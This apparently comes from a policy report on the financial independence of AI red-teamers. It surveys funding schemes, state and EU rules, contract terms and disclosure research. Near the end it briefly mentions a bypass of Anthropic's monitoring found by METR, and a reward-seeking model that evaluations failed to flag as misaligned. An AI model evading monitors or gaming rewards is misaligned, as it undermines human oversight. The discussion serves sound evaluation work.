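Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Each large developer would contribute perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spent \$100 billion would pay \$50 million, and one that spent \$19 billion would pay \$9.5 million. The fund would choose the evaluators and pay them, so no evaluator would bill the company it tested. An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, and would set minimum standards for evaluators' experience and security. Evaluators would also have to move to another developer after a set period and have a protected way to report interference.

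The amounts look adequate. One contribution of \$50 million would be about 70% of what METR raised in its recent six-month fundraising period, and the fund would grow as developers spent more. Koivula and Tlaie wrote that philanthropy was too unpredictable and too small to support the field. METR and Epoch have since raised much more. This weakens the argument as it applies to the best-known evaluators, but does little to help a new firm without a reputation among donors.

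Who controls the fund matters more than how much it has. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring the founding members together and provide the first money. The nuclear industry's trade association similarly hired Wackenhut to attack the plants that Wackenhut guarded. Pooling the money did not remove the conflict of interest, because the industry still chose the tester. A fund whose board answered to developers could likewise prefer evaluators who caused them little trouble. An independent board would be better, but a developer that disliked its results could still threaten to leave unless the law required it to contribute.

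A third party could also assign evaluators without handling the money. The developer would pay a fixed fee, and the third party would draw an evaluator from a list of qualified ones. This resembles the random assignment in the Gujarat experiment. If the developer had no say in who got the next job, an evaluator would have no reason to fear losing it over a serious finding, provided that the third party did not quietly drop evaluators after developers complained.

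Assigning evaluators is harder for AI red-teaming than for factory audits because few organisations can do some of the work. Measuring chimney smoke is a fairly standard job, but only a handful of evaluators can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. A random draw between two firms is still better than letting the developer choose, because neither firm gains by pleasing it. But the draw may pick a firm that is working for a competitor, or one with less experience of the danger being tested. The assigning body could reduce these risks by drawing separately for each specialty and letting a developer object to an evaluator on stated grounds, such as a tie to a rival. It would have to publish the objections, or developers could use them to exclude the strictest firms.

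Neither a fund nor an assigning body can give an evaluator access to a model. A developer could accept its assigned tester and then provide only three days of access to a restricted version. Someone also has to check the quality of the tests, since an evaluator with guaranteed work has less need to prove itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. The non-profit could revoke an evaluator's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. An evaluator that filed a careless clean report would then risk its whole business, provided the overseer could detect the carelessness.

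## What standards and laws require

METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio wrote their own conflict-of-interest policies and can change them at any time. A shared standard or a law can hold many evaluators to the same terms. Several such standards and laws now exist, but they are mostly aimed at auditors, who check whether a company complies with a rule. They often don't cover red-teamers who attack a model for its developer.

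### AEF-1 and OpenAI's playbook

AEF-1 is a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a check on whether an evaluation met minimum conditions, such as enough access and time, and the evaluator's freedom to choose its methods and present its results. It applies to one evaluation at a time and does not license the evaluator.

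SecureBio helped write the standard and has published how it meets each part. Under "Minimizing Conflicts of Interest", it lists the financial rules described in the previous section, including its refusal of funding "contingent on the results of our work". These commitments are SecureBio's own, and other Forum members may meet the standard differently.

Some of SecureBio's other commitments limit what a developer can do after the test. A developer may read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but it may not remove a result for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions. Without such terms, a developer that could not pay for a favourable report might still get one by removing unfavourable results.

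AEF-1 has no legal force, so an evaluator that broke it would mainly risk its reputation. Bak-Coleman's objections to its check on employment and its failure to address future access also remain. Adan and colleagues add a related objection, that the standard assumes an evaluator who already has enough access to be worth assessing. They studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests, but did not control the computing power, data, funding or model access, never had more than partial independence. That finding is partly true by definition, since their framework counts control over such resources as part of independence. Their distinction between grants and a developer's free credits is more useful here. They treat a grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but free credits as only partly so, because the developer can withdraw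 them.

Other guidance is weaker. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes that evaluators signal any potential conflicts of interest, which would let a tester keep her shares as long as she mentioned them. OpenAI's playbook for third-party evaluations, published in May 2026, covers how to design a test and judge whether its results are valid, but it doesn't cover evaluators' finances, so a tester could follow all of its advice while owning \$1 million in OpenAI shares.

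### California's ban on result-dependent pay

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first, SB 813, creates a state designation, "independent verification organization", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria.

The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) bans pay that depends on results. A designated organisation may accept reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not terms "which condition any payment or the amount of any payment on the results". This rules out a fee for a clean report. It apparently also rules out bounties, and perhaps even a bonus for finding planted weaknesses.

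A bonus for an on-time release is harder to classify. A launch can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the test, so a developer could argue that the bonus is not conditional on the results. The agency could still object under the broader criterion that financial relationships must not affect the organisation's judgment. An explicit ban on deployment-linked pay would have avoided this argument.

SB 813 has no specific rule on share ownership. It requires an organisation to identify and manage its conflicts of interest, which could mean making a tester sell her shares, keeping her off the job or just recording that she owns them. The organisation must also have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. That phrase does not cover financial dependence, so a firm that earned 60% of its revenue from one developer might still qualify if it persuaded the agency that the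 money did not influence its conclusions.

Each designated organisation must submit a yearly report to the agency and the state legislature that includes any funding changes that bear on its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. The law does not require the organisation to include this information in its reports on individual models, where a reader would most want it. The agency must also set up procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and these must take account of conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports.

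Developers do not have to hire a designated organisation. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 counts as relevant evidence, though not as proof that the developer was careful. This makes a favourable audit more valuable to developers and may give them a reason to use the scheme.

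The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers will know which tests are realistic, but their employers are future customers of the organisations whose independence the criteria are supposed to protect.

### California's register of AI auditors

The second law, AB 1405, is compulsory for the auditors it covers. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Registered auditors face four main limits:

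- **Interests.** They may not conduct the audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" their independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest by itself.
- **Their own work.** They may not evaluate anything that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the company.
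- **Future jobs.** An individual may not seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.
- **Past jobs.** A firm may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had a job at the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or material participation in it.

Unlike the SEC's rule for financial auditors, the rule on interests does not automatically ban auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Presumably a \$500 holding would be allowed and a \$500,000 holding would not, but auditors will have to judge the cases in between. It is also unclear how the rule applies to a firm's staff. The law defines an auditor as a person, partnership or corporation, so when a firm registers, the rule most obviously covers the firm's own interests. The agency could argue that a firm which assigned a large shareholder to the audit had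 failed to exercise impartial judgment, or use its power to adopt further standards that explicitly cover staff holdings.

AB 1405 does not repeat SB 813's ban on pay that depends on the audit's results. A fee that doubled for a clean report would probably still break the rule on interests, and it would be hard to defend as reasonable pay. A modest bonus would be easier to defend, especially if the auditor could have earned the same amount elsewhere as a flat fee.

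The rule against auditing one's own work would stop a firm from auditing a safeguard it had built for the developer. Under that rule alone, the firm could still report a flaw and then sell the fix, though that business might count as an interest that impairs independence.

Earlier drafts were stricter, and summaries of them are still easy to find. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft with a broader ban on financial interests and a 12-month ban on taking a job with the company after the audit.

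| Subject | Earlier drafts | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | None, except what the audit itself requires | None that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
| Joining the company | Not for 12 months after the audit | Not while taking part in the audit |
| Having worked for the company | No audit if it employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | Rules out individuals whose job there materially involved the subject of the audit |
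| Start of the scheme | 2027 | 2029 |

The change to the rule on past jobs seems sensible, because it lets a firm use a former employee of the developer who worked on something unrelated. The change to the rule on future jobs has a bigger drawback, because the enacted law gives up the benefits of a cooling-off period. A tester can now open job talks with the developer the day after her part in the audit ends. The law also binds only the auditor's side. If the developer makes her an unsolicited offer halfway through, she must not negotiate or accept, but she could perhaps leave the offer unanswered until she has finished.

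The auditor gives the company a report that must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in evidence or access. This should make it harder to pass off a shallow audit as a thorough one. The public register will list each auditor's business details, certifications and methods, but auditors do not have to list their shareholdings, main clients or funders there.

Enforcement is likely to depend on tip-offs. Anyone will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website, and the law will bar audit firms from stopping or punishing employees who do so. This could be the law's most useful protection, since a colleague is more likely than a state official to know that a tester owns shares or is discussing a job. The agency can remove an auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision, and can refer the case to the state's attorney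 general.

Accountants licensed in California count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards generally ban accountants from investing directly in clients whose claims they examine. An accountant may therefore face a stricter rule on owning shares than a specialist AI evaluator doing the same audit.

### Illinois's compulsory audit

California regulates auditors but does not require developers to hire one. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to pay for an independent audit every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later.

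According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but no payment may depend on the results. Because the ban on financial interests applies in both directions, it also stops a developer from hiring an audit firm in which it owns a stake, which a rule on the auditor's shares alone would not do.

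Which firms are eligible depends on what counts as a financial interest. A strict reading could exclude an audit firm that owned a few of the developer's shares through an index fund. A joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic is harder to classify. A share of its profits looks like a financial interest, while an ordinary contract to supply software might not. The strict reading would be simple to apply but could leave very few large firms eligible.

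*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* surveys state laws and shows that no state body approves auditors in advance. Each developer therefore chooses its own auditor and can replace it the following year. Even an auditor that owns no shares in the developer and charges a flat fee would want to keep the client, and the Illinois rules don't address this incentive.

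The audit also differs from red-teaming. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the part of the law on frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack the safeguards against biological misuse before each launch. The auditor could confirm that the experts were hired and filed a report, but might never ask whether they had tried hard or owned shares in the developer, unless the developer had also promised in the framework to check.

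An auditor might hire its own red-teamers. It must have experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models, so the legislators evidently expected it to bring in specialists. But the financial ban names only the developer and the auditor. If the auditor hires a freelance red-teamer who owns \$500,000 of the developer's shares, the state would have to argue that her financial interest counts as the auditor's.

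Publication gives outsiders some chance to notice a weak audit. According to the software distributor Carahsoft, the law requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and to send the audit to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Carahsoft lists penalties of up to \$1 million for a first violation and \$3 million for each later one. The larger fine is about 0.002% of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in September 2026, so bad publicity would probably worry a large developer more. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so a customer who relied on a biased audit could not sue under it.

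### Pilots and proposals elsewhere

*Key Institutional Considerations* also lists several earlier-stage schemes. Connecticut passed a pilot in May 2026 that lets the state approve up to five verification organisations. Companies that pass their checks can use the result in civil cases. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke an organisation's licence if it lost its independence from the AI industry. Neither scheme would force a developer to undergo an assessment.

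Two federal proposals go further. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to be assessed twice a year by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license the assessors, and would protect them from lawsuits except for willful misconduct. There is a case for some protection, because an assessor that could be sued over every missed flaw might refuse the work or charge very high fees. But the draft would also protect a tester who stopped early because the result looked right to her, along with her firm.

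### The EU code and the White House Accord

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. As Koivula and Tlaie point out, it sets out when developers need independent assessments. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and when the developer has searched early and properly for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

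The code calls for evaluators to be independent but has nothing like the SEC's detailed provisions on shares, family members and funds. It also does not stop developers from paying for the evaluation. If only three organisations can assess a particular biological risk and all three have ties to the developer, a stricter financial rule that disqualified them could, under the second exception, leave the model with no outside test. A test by a conflicted evaluator, with the conflict disclosed, would probably be better than none.

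The code also calls for evaluators to have appropriate access to the model, so a developer could not easily satisfy it by giving a well-qualified tester one afternoon with the public version. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers' compliance with the AI Act, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. It cannot fine evaluators, so the developer would have to deal with a tester who hid her shares.

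The White House Accord of September 2026, which promises an independent external auditor or evaluator, is looser still. It is voluntary, so a company that stretched the meaning of "independent" would face criticism but no penalty. People could disagree about whether an evaluator that earned most of its income from the developer would qualify.

### Hiring algorithms and banks

New York City has had a rule on AI auditors' finances for longer than any of these. Its Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions to get an independent bias audit within the year before they use the tool, and to publish a summary. Under the city's rules, an auditor is not independent if it helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, if it works for the employer or the tool's vendor during the audit, or if it has a direct financial interest, or a material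 indirect one, in either of them. The SEC makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect investments. The employer or vendor may pay for the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023, with penalties of \$500 to \$1,500 per violation.

The audit leaves much less room for bias than red-teaming does. The auditor mainly calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, and a second auditor with the same data should get the same ratios. New York applies a clear financial rule to this repeatable test, while open-ended attacks on AI models, which are much harder to repeat, usually have no such rule.

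European banking rules, by contrast, require real red-teaming but include little about the red-teamers' finances. Regulation 2022/2554, usually called DORA, has applied since January 2025. Under it, banks and other financial institutions chosen by their supervisors must have testers attack their live systems, normally at least every three years. Article 27 requires testers to be highly reputable, have expertise in red-teaming, be certified or follow a formal code of conduct, and have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

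Article 27's explicit rule on conflicts of interest applies to a bank's own staff. A bank's supervisor must approve any internal testers and check that the bank has avoided conflicts of interest in designing and carrying out the test. The largest banks must always use external testers, and others must use one for at least every third test. Article 27 does not mention an external tester's shares in the bank or pay that depends on the findings. The EU seems to have seen employment as the main threat to independence and hiring an outsider as the solution.

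The banks' supervisors make up for some of this. They approve the test's scope and confirm afterwards that it met the requirements, whereas an AI developer usually does both itself. The insurance protects less against lax testing, because a bank would have to show that the tester missed a flaw through negligence rather than bad luck.

### Which rules reach a red-teamer

None of the rules in this section would require a freelance red-teamer with \$40,000 in Anthropic shares to disclose them, or to sell them before taking a three-week contract in 2027 to look for jailbreaks in Anthropic's next model. She is not a designated organisation under SB 813, AB 1405 will not apply until 2029, and Illinois's audits do not start until 2028. The SEC's rule covers auditors of companies' accounts, and the FDA's covers clinical investigators. Insider-trading law does limit what she can do with the shares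 once she finds a serious flaw.

Even in 2029, AB 1405's rules on auditors' past and future jobs may not apply to a contracted red-teamer. The bill's definition of an auditor is broad enough to include her, since it covers any person who assesses an AI model on behalf of someone else, but her work may not count as a covered audit. If the developer's security team hires her to find jailbreaks that it can patch, she is probably not checking whether the company has the controls that state law requires. If a registered firm asks her to attack the same model as part of a compliance audit, the rules apply to her personally, even if she uses the same prompts.

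A developer can therefore avoid most of these rules by commissioning a test instead of an audit, even if it later cites the result as evidence that the model was safe to release. A law could close that gap by applying its financial rules to any outside test that a developer publicly relies on, whether or not the contract is for an audit.

Rules on financial independence reach an ordinary red-teamer most directly through her employer. If she works for an evaluator that has adopted AEF-1, the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy can apply to every test she runs. A freelancer hired directly by the developer has no such employer, so she isn't covered in this way.

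| Rule | Whom it binds | Interests it bars | Can the company under test pay? | What must be disclosed | Enforcer and start | Does it reach an individual red-teamer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1, as SecureBio applies it | Evaluators that adopt it | Result-dependent pay; developer control | Yes, to cover costs | Funding and other conflicts, in every public report | No legal enforcer; in use now | Through her employer |
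| California SB 813 | Organisations that seek the state's designation | Result-dependent pay; operational or management dependence; unmanaged conflicts | Yes, at market rates | Relevant changes in funding, yearly to the state | Government Operations Agency; criteria due by January 2028 | Only in work for a designated organisation |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors checking compliance with state law | Interests likely to impair independence; auditing their own work; some past jobs; job-seeking during the audit | Yes, reasonable pay | Limits of the audit, to the company; no list of holdings | Government Operations Agency; January 2029 | Yes, if she works on a covered audit |
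| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | A financial interest in either direction; result-dependent pay | Yes | Summary and redacted report | Attorney general; audits from January 2028 | Unclear if the auditor subcontracts to her |
| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Ties that make an evaluator not independent; no detailed list | Yes | Evaluation results, to the AI Office | European Commission, under the AI Act; fines possible since August 2026 | Only through the developer's choice of evaluator |
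| White House Accord | Companies that signed it | Depends on the meaning of "independent" | Not ruled out | No enforceable duty | None; September 2026 | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Direct and material indirect financial interests; jobs with the employer or vendor; work on the tool | Yes | Summary of the audit | City consumer and worker department; July 2023 | Only if she audits a hiring tool |
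| EU Regulation 2022/2554, Article 27 | Banks and other financial institutions | Conflicts among internal testers; no rule on outsiders' shares | Yes | Test results, to the supervisor | Financial supervisors; January 2025 | Yes, for skill and insurance, but only in finance |

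## Screening testers and writing the contract

No law requires a freelance red-teamer to disclose any shares she owns in a developer before she attacks its model, so the client (whoever commissions the test) has to ask. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends disclosure and recusal for financial conflicts, and warns that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. Screening has the same limit, because a client can ask about shares but has no good way to find out whether a candidate secretly thinks the developer should shut down.

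### The steps in order

1. Before anyone applies, the client announces which interests it will ask about and that it will publish any it allows.
2. Each candidate declares her direct holdings in the developer and those of her spouse and dependants. She also declares other income from the developer, past jobs there, current job talks, and bets on its share price or release dates.
3. Someone outside the product team checks the declaration. The product team wants to launch, so it may be glad to accept whoever can start on Monday. A third party is better than the developer's own compliance staff, who probably own its shares themselves.
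4. The reviewer clears the candidate, asks her to divest first, recuses her from this developer's models or rejects her altogether, and records the reason. Rejection is for people who lie on the form or refuse a necessary condition.
5. The tester signs the contract before she gets access to the model.
6. During the work, she reports any change, such as an inheritance or a job offer, within one working day. She stops testing until the reviewer has decided what to do.
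7. The published report states who paid her, how much, and which interests the reviewer allowed.
8. Afterwards, limits on trading the developer's shares and on taking a job there continue for a fixed period.

### Five candidates for one job

Suppose a developer listed its shares two months ago and wants three red-teamers to spend three weeks attacking a new AI model's safeguards against hacking. Five people apply. The figures are invented, and the hours come from the earlier effort model, in which a finding lowers the share price by 5% and a tester with no stake spends 69 hours searching.

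Ruth worked for the developer until last year. She has \$400,000 in vested shares that a lock-up prevents her from selling for another four months. A finding would cost her \$20,000, so she would search for about 44 hours. The reviewer recuses her. She knows the systems better than the other candidates, so the client asks her to suggest places to attack, and the testers add these to their own plans. They shouldn't treat her list as complete, because she might unintentionally leave out a weak spot. A client that badly needed her could try a fixed sale price like Hogarth's, if the lock-up allowed it. A rule like the FDA's for drug trials would let her test the model if the client disclosed her shares and took steps to limit bias. Recusal seems better here because other good testers are available and she will be free to sell soon.

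Tom has \$300,000 in an index fund that has 2% of its money invested in the developer, so his indirect stake is \$6,000. A finding would cost him \$300, and the prospect of that loss shortens his search by about 20 minutes. The reviewer clears him. The SEC's rule for auditors would also allow the fund, but a strict reading of Apollo Research's norms would exclude him.

Priya owns no shares in the developer, but her husband sells its products to businesses and has \$200,000 in unvested shares. If she cares about the household's money as much as her own, she would search for 58 hours. She can't sell his shares, and even without them his job would give her a reason to want a successful launch, so the reviewer recuses her. If he worked in the canteen and held no equity, clients could reasonably choose different rules. One might clear her and disclose the marriage, while another might bar anyone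 whose spouse worked for the developer, because that rule is easier to apply and explain.

Gareth has no shares either, but a product manager has promised him \$20,000 if the model ships by the end of March. If a finding were certain to prevent that, the promise would have the same effect as Ruth's shares. Unlike her shares, the promise is easy to remove, so the reviewer cancels the bonus and offers to raise Gareth's fixed fee instead. If Gareth thought the model had an 80% chance of shipping on time, an extra \$16,000 would leave him no worse off on average. The reviewer clears him once he and the manager confirm in writing that the promise is void, and checks whether the manager has made the same offer to anyone else. If Gareth insisted on the bonus, the reviewer would reject him. Some regulators accept disclosure of result-dependent pay, but a client seems to have little reason to settle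 for disclosure when it can change the pay.

Ines is one of the few specialists in attacks on industrial equipment, and she writes on her form that she would like to work for the developer one day. The reviewer clears her on condition that she and the developer don't discuss a job until six months after the report. Rejecting her for an honest answer would mainly encourage later candidates not to disclose similar hopes. If she already had an offer, the reviewer would disqualify her.

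Rules differ most on cases like Ines's. California's AB 1405 would let her start job talks as soon as her part in an audit ended. Charnock and colleagues cite a US law that bars certain senior bank examiners, for one year, from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. They also suggest a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins one of the developer's competitors, to protect the developer's secrets. If Ines accepted both restrictions, she could be unable to work for any large AI company for months, so the client should either pay her for that time or drop the restriction on joining competitors.

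The client hires Tom, Gareth and Ines.

### Terms to write into the contract

All three could sign a contract with these terms:

- The tester holds no direct stake in the developer and makes no bets on its share price or release dates. This applies from before she gets access until the developer has released or cancelled the model and what she knows is public or out of date.
- The developer owes her a fixed fee whatever she finds and whether or not it releases the model. It offers no bonus, grant or other payment that depends on either.
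- She works at least 70 hours, and may ask for more if she has an unfinished lead.
- She rates the severity of her findings, using criteria that both sides agreed before she saw the model.
- She may publish her report after the developer has had 14 days to correct facts and point out confidential details. She may take an urgent finding to a named outside body at any time.
- The developer may not end the job, reduce her access, sue her or refuse her future work because of an adverse finding.

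If the contract makes payment due "on acceptance of the report", the developer can withhold the money until the tester softens her conclusions. The developer should instead pay part of the fee at the start and the rest when she delivers the report.

UMass Chan Medical School's *Independence and Safeguards* describes a similar division of control in assessments of AI systems for medical education. The assessors lock their scenarios and scoring criteria before they see a system's answers, and the applicant can correct facts but not ratings. Red-teamers need a little more freedom, because a new kind of attack may not fit any agreed category. The tester could add a category and explain why. The developer may know better than the tester how much damage a partial exploit could do, so it should be able to print its own rating beside hers.

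The right to publish is probably the hardest term to obtain. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could review findings for accuracy and publish a response. They also mention exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but it could also let the developer block any unfavorable report by withdrawing after reading the draft. A contract with an exit clause should let the tester announce that the developer withdrew, and when.

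Some findings, such as a working jailbreak for biological weapons, are too dangerous to publish. A tester who makes one needs someone outside the product team to report it to, perhaps a safety committee of the developer's board and, if that fails, a government institute. She also shouldn't have to wait for the final report to raise it. At UMass Chan Medical School, the clinical director can pause an assessment over a significant safety concern, and the assessors may report urgent findings early.

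The ban on penalties is hard to enforce once the job is over, because the developer can give another reason for not rehiring the tester. The developer can also misuse an honest report by quoting "no serious flaws" without mentioning how long the testers looked. Apollo Research refuses work that would lead to its results being misrepresented. A freelancer could get some of the same protection from a clause that requires the developer to state the hours, access and scope of the test whenever it cites the result.

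A well-known evaluator may be able to insist on most of these terms, but a freelancer usually can't. Outsiders also may not know which terms a freelancer got. Adan and colleagues had to judge evaluators' access and independence from observable signs because the contracts were not public. If a developer published its standard contract, readers could check the terms themselves.

### Why disclosure alone is weak

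Hiring Ruth and mentioning her shares in the report, so that readers could make allowances, would be much simpler. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested how well this works. Students playing "estimators" saw a jar of coins from about three feet away for ten seconds and guessed its value, with help from "advisers" who had examined it closely. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, as did some advisers, but other advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For one group of these conflicted advisers, the estimator also saw a note in large type below the advice, explaining how the adviser was paid. The figures below come from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and cover 147 students and six jars worth \$18.16 on average.

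| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | \$16.48 | \$20.16 | \$24.16 |
| Average guess | \$14.21 | \$16.81 | \$18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | \$5.25 | \$5.14 | \$6.69 |

Disclosure made the conflicted advisers inflate their advice by another \$4. Estimators moved further from the advice, but only by about \$2.50, and that change could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Cain and colleagues suggest that the advisers may have felt less guilty about misleading people who had been warned, or may have exaggerated to compensate because they expected estimators to discount their advice.

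The coin jars were an awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice could accidentally bring a guess closer to the truth. A second experiment therefore asked 261 people about the prices of real houses, which had sold for about \$190,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested about \$236,000 without disclosure and \$255,000 with it. Sah later repeated the house experiment and also found that advice was more biased with disclosure. She found little or no effect on the estimators' guesses, but across the two studies combined, estimators earned less when they knew about the conflict.

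The comparison with Ruth is loose because a red-teamer does not advise anyone on the price of a house. If disclosure affected a red-teamer in the same way, she might stop searching sooner because readers had been warned, or describe a clean result more confidently to overcome their doubts, though nobody seems to have tested for either effect.

*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews later experiments, by Koch and Schmidt and by Church and Kuang, in which disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or their audience could punish them. Cain and Banker object that advisers in those experiments knew the right answer within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was obviously lying. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection matters for red-teaming because a tester who gave up early can nearly always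 say that the flaw was hard to find. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers showed little bias when clients could choose them on their record, but adding disclosure led to biased advice that was hard to detect.

Professionals may respond better to disclosure than students do. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure typically made professional financial and medical advisers less biased, apparently because it reminded them to put clients first. For a red-teamer, though, the client may be the developer, and putting the developer first could mean going easy on its model. The reminder would work better if red-teamers thought of the public as their client.

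Readers also have trouble using disclosures. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial at a medical journal, covering 1,480 manuscripts, in which about half of the 838 reviewers saw authors' declarations. Papers with declared conflicts scored 2.96 out of 5 from reviewers who saw the declarations and 2.85 from those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Reviewers nevertheless believed they could correct for a conflict they knew about. They may have had good reason not to change their scores, since they could inspect each paper's methods, whereas someone reading a clean red-team report usually can't see how hard the tester tried.

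Disclosure in person can even make people more compliant. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain) found that it can lower people's trust in advice while increasing the pressure they feel to follow it. An engineer who had just heard about Ruth's shares might feel rude asking her to test for another week. *Disclosures About Disclosures* (Taha and Petrocelli) found that people discounted advice more when the adviser added that the law required the disclosure, partly because a bare admission made the adviser seem trustworthy. A report could therefore state that the contract required the tester to declare her interests.

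Disclosure seems most useful when people can still avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers helped someone estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When the advisers could not avoid a conflict, their advice was too high by 92 dots on average with disclosure and by 29 without it. In a second experiment, advisers could choose between conflicted pay and pay for accuracy. Some 63% took the conflicted pay when it would stay secret, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it, and the average bias fell from 62 dots to 8. The client in the example therefore announces its disclosure rule before anyone applies, so that a candidate with ordinary listed shares has time to sell them.

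### Checking how hard testers tried

Even a tester with no conflicts of interest can be lazy. A log of every attempt, with times and the model's replies, would show some of what she did. Charnock and colleagues recommend logging evaluators' activity to catch unintended access, and the same records could show how much effort a tester made. A third party should keep a copy that neither the tester nor the developer can edit.

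What a tester did after a partial success is better evidence of diligence than the number of attempts she made, because a script can make thousands overnight. If a bakery's chatbot revealed that its discount code began with RYE, a diligent tester would spend the next few attempts on the remaining letters, while a half-hearted one might move on. A log of her attempts can't show which promising attacks never occurred to her. It can also expose her unpublished methods, and a developer that read it live could patch each weakness before she finished exploring it. The contract should therefore keep the product team away from the log until she has reported. Nobody can promise complete secrecy, though. Charnock and colleagues note that a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach.

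Comparing a second team's results with the first's gives a rough estimate of how many flaws were missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws, the second finds 10 without seeing those results, and 6 are the same. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The teams found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the easier flaws.

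Hiring a second team is worthwhile mainly because it may try different attacks, and because one slack team no longer ruins the whole test. With the earlier figures, if two unbiased testers each search for 69 hours and both file clean reports, the chance of a remaining flaw falls from 14% to 4%. In that model, one unbiased tester who worked for twice as long would do the same.

Planted flaws measure a tester's detection rate more directly. The client could create realistic flaws by undoing its fixes for jailbreaks that earlier testers found. It could also copy the single-setting bypass that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Someone outside the product team would plant the flaws and give a sealed list of them to a third party, so that the client could not later dismiss a real finding as a planted one. The testers would know that there were planted flaws but not how many, because they might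 stop looking once they had found that number.

Ten planted flaws give only a rough estimate of a tester's detection rate. If Ines finds seven, her rate is probably between 35% and 93%. If the prior chance of a serious flaw was 40%, a clean report from her would lower it to between about 5% and 30%. If she found 28 out of 40 over four jobs, that range would narrow to about 10% to 24%. The planted flaws also have to be about as hard to find as real ones, and the client must remove them before release and check that none remain.

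Known problems can also be used to test automated checks. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations missed severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

### Cost and privacy

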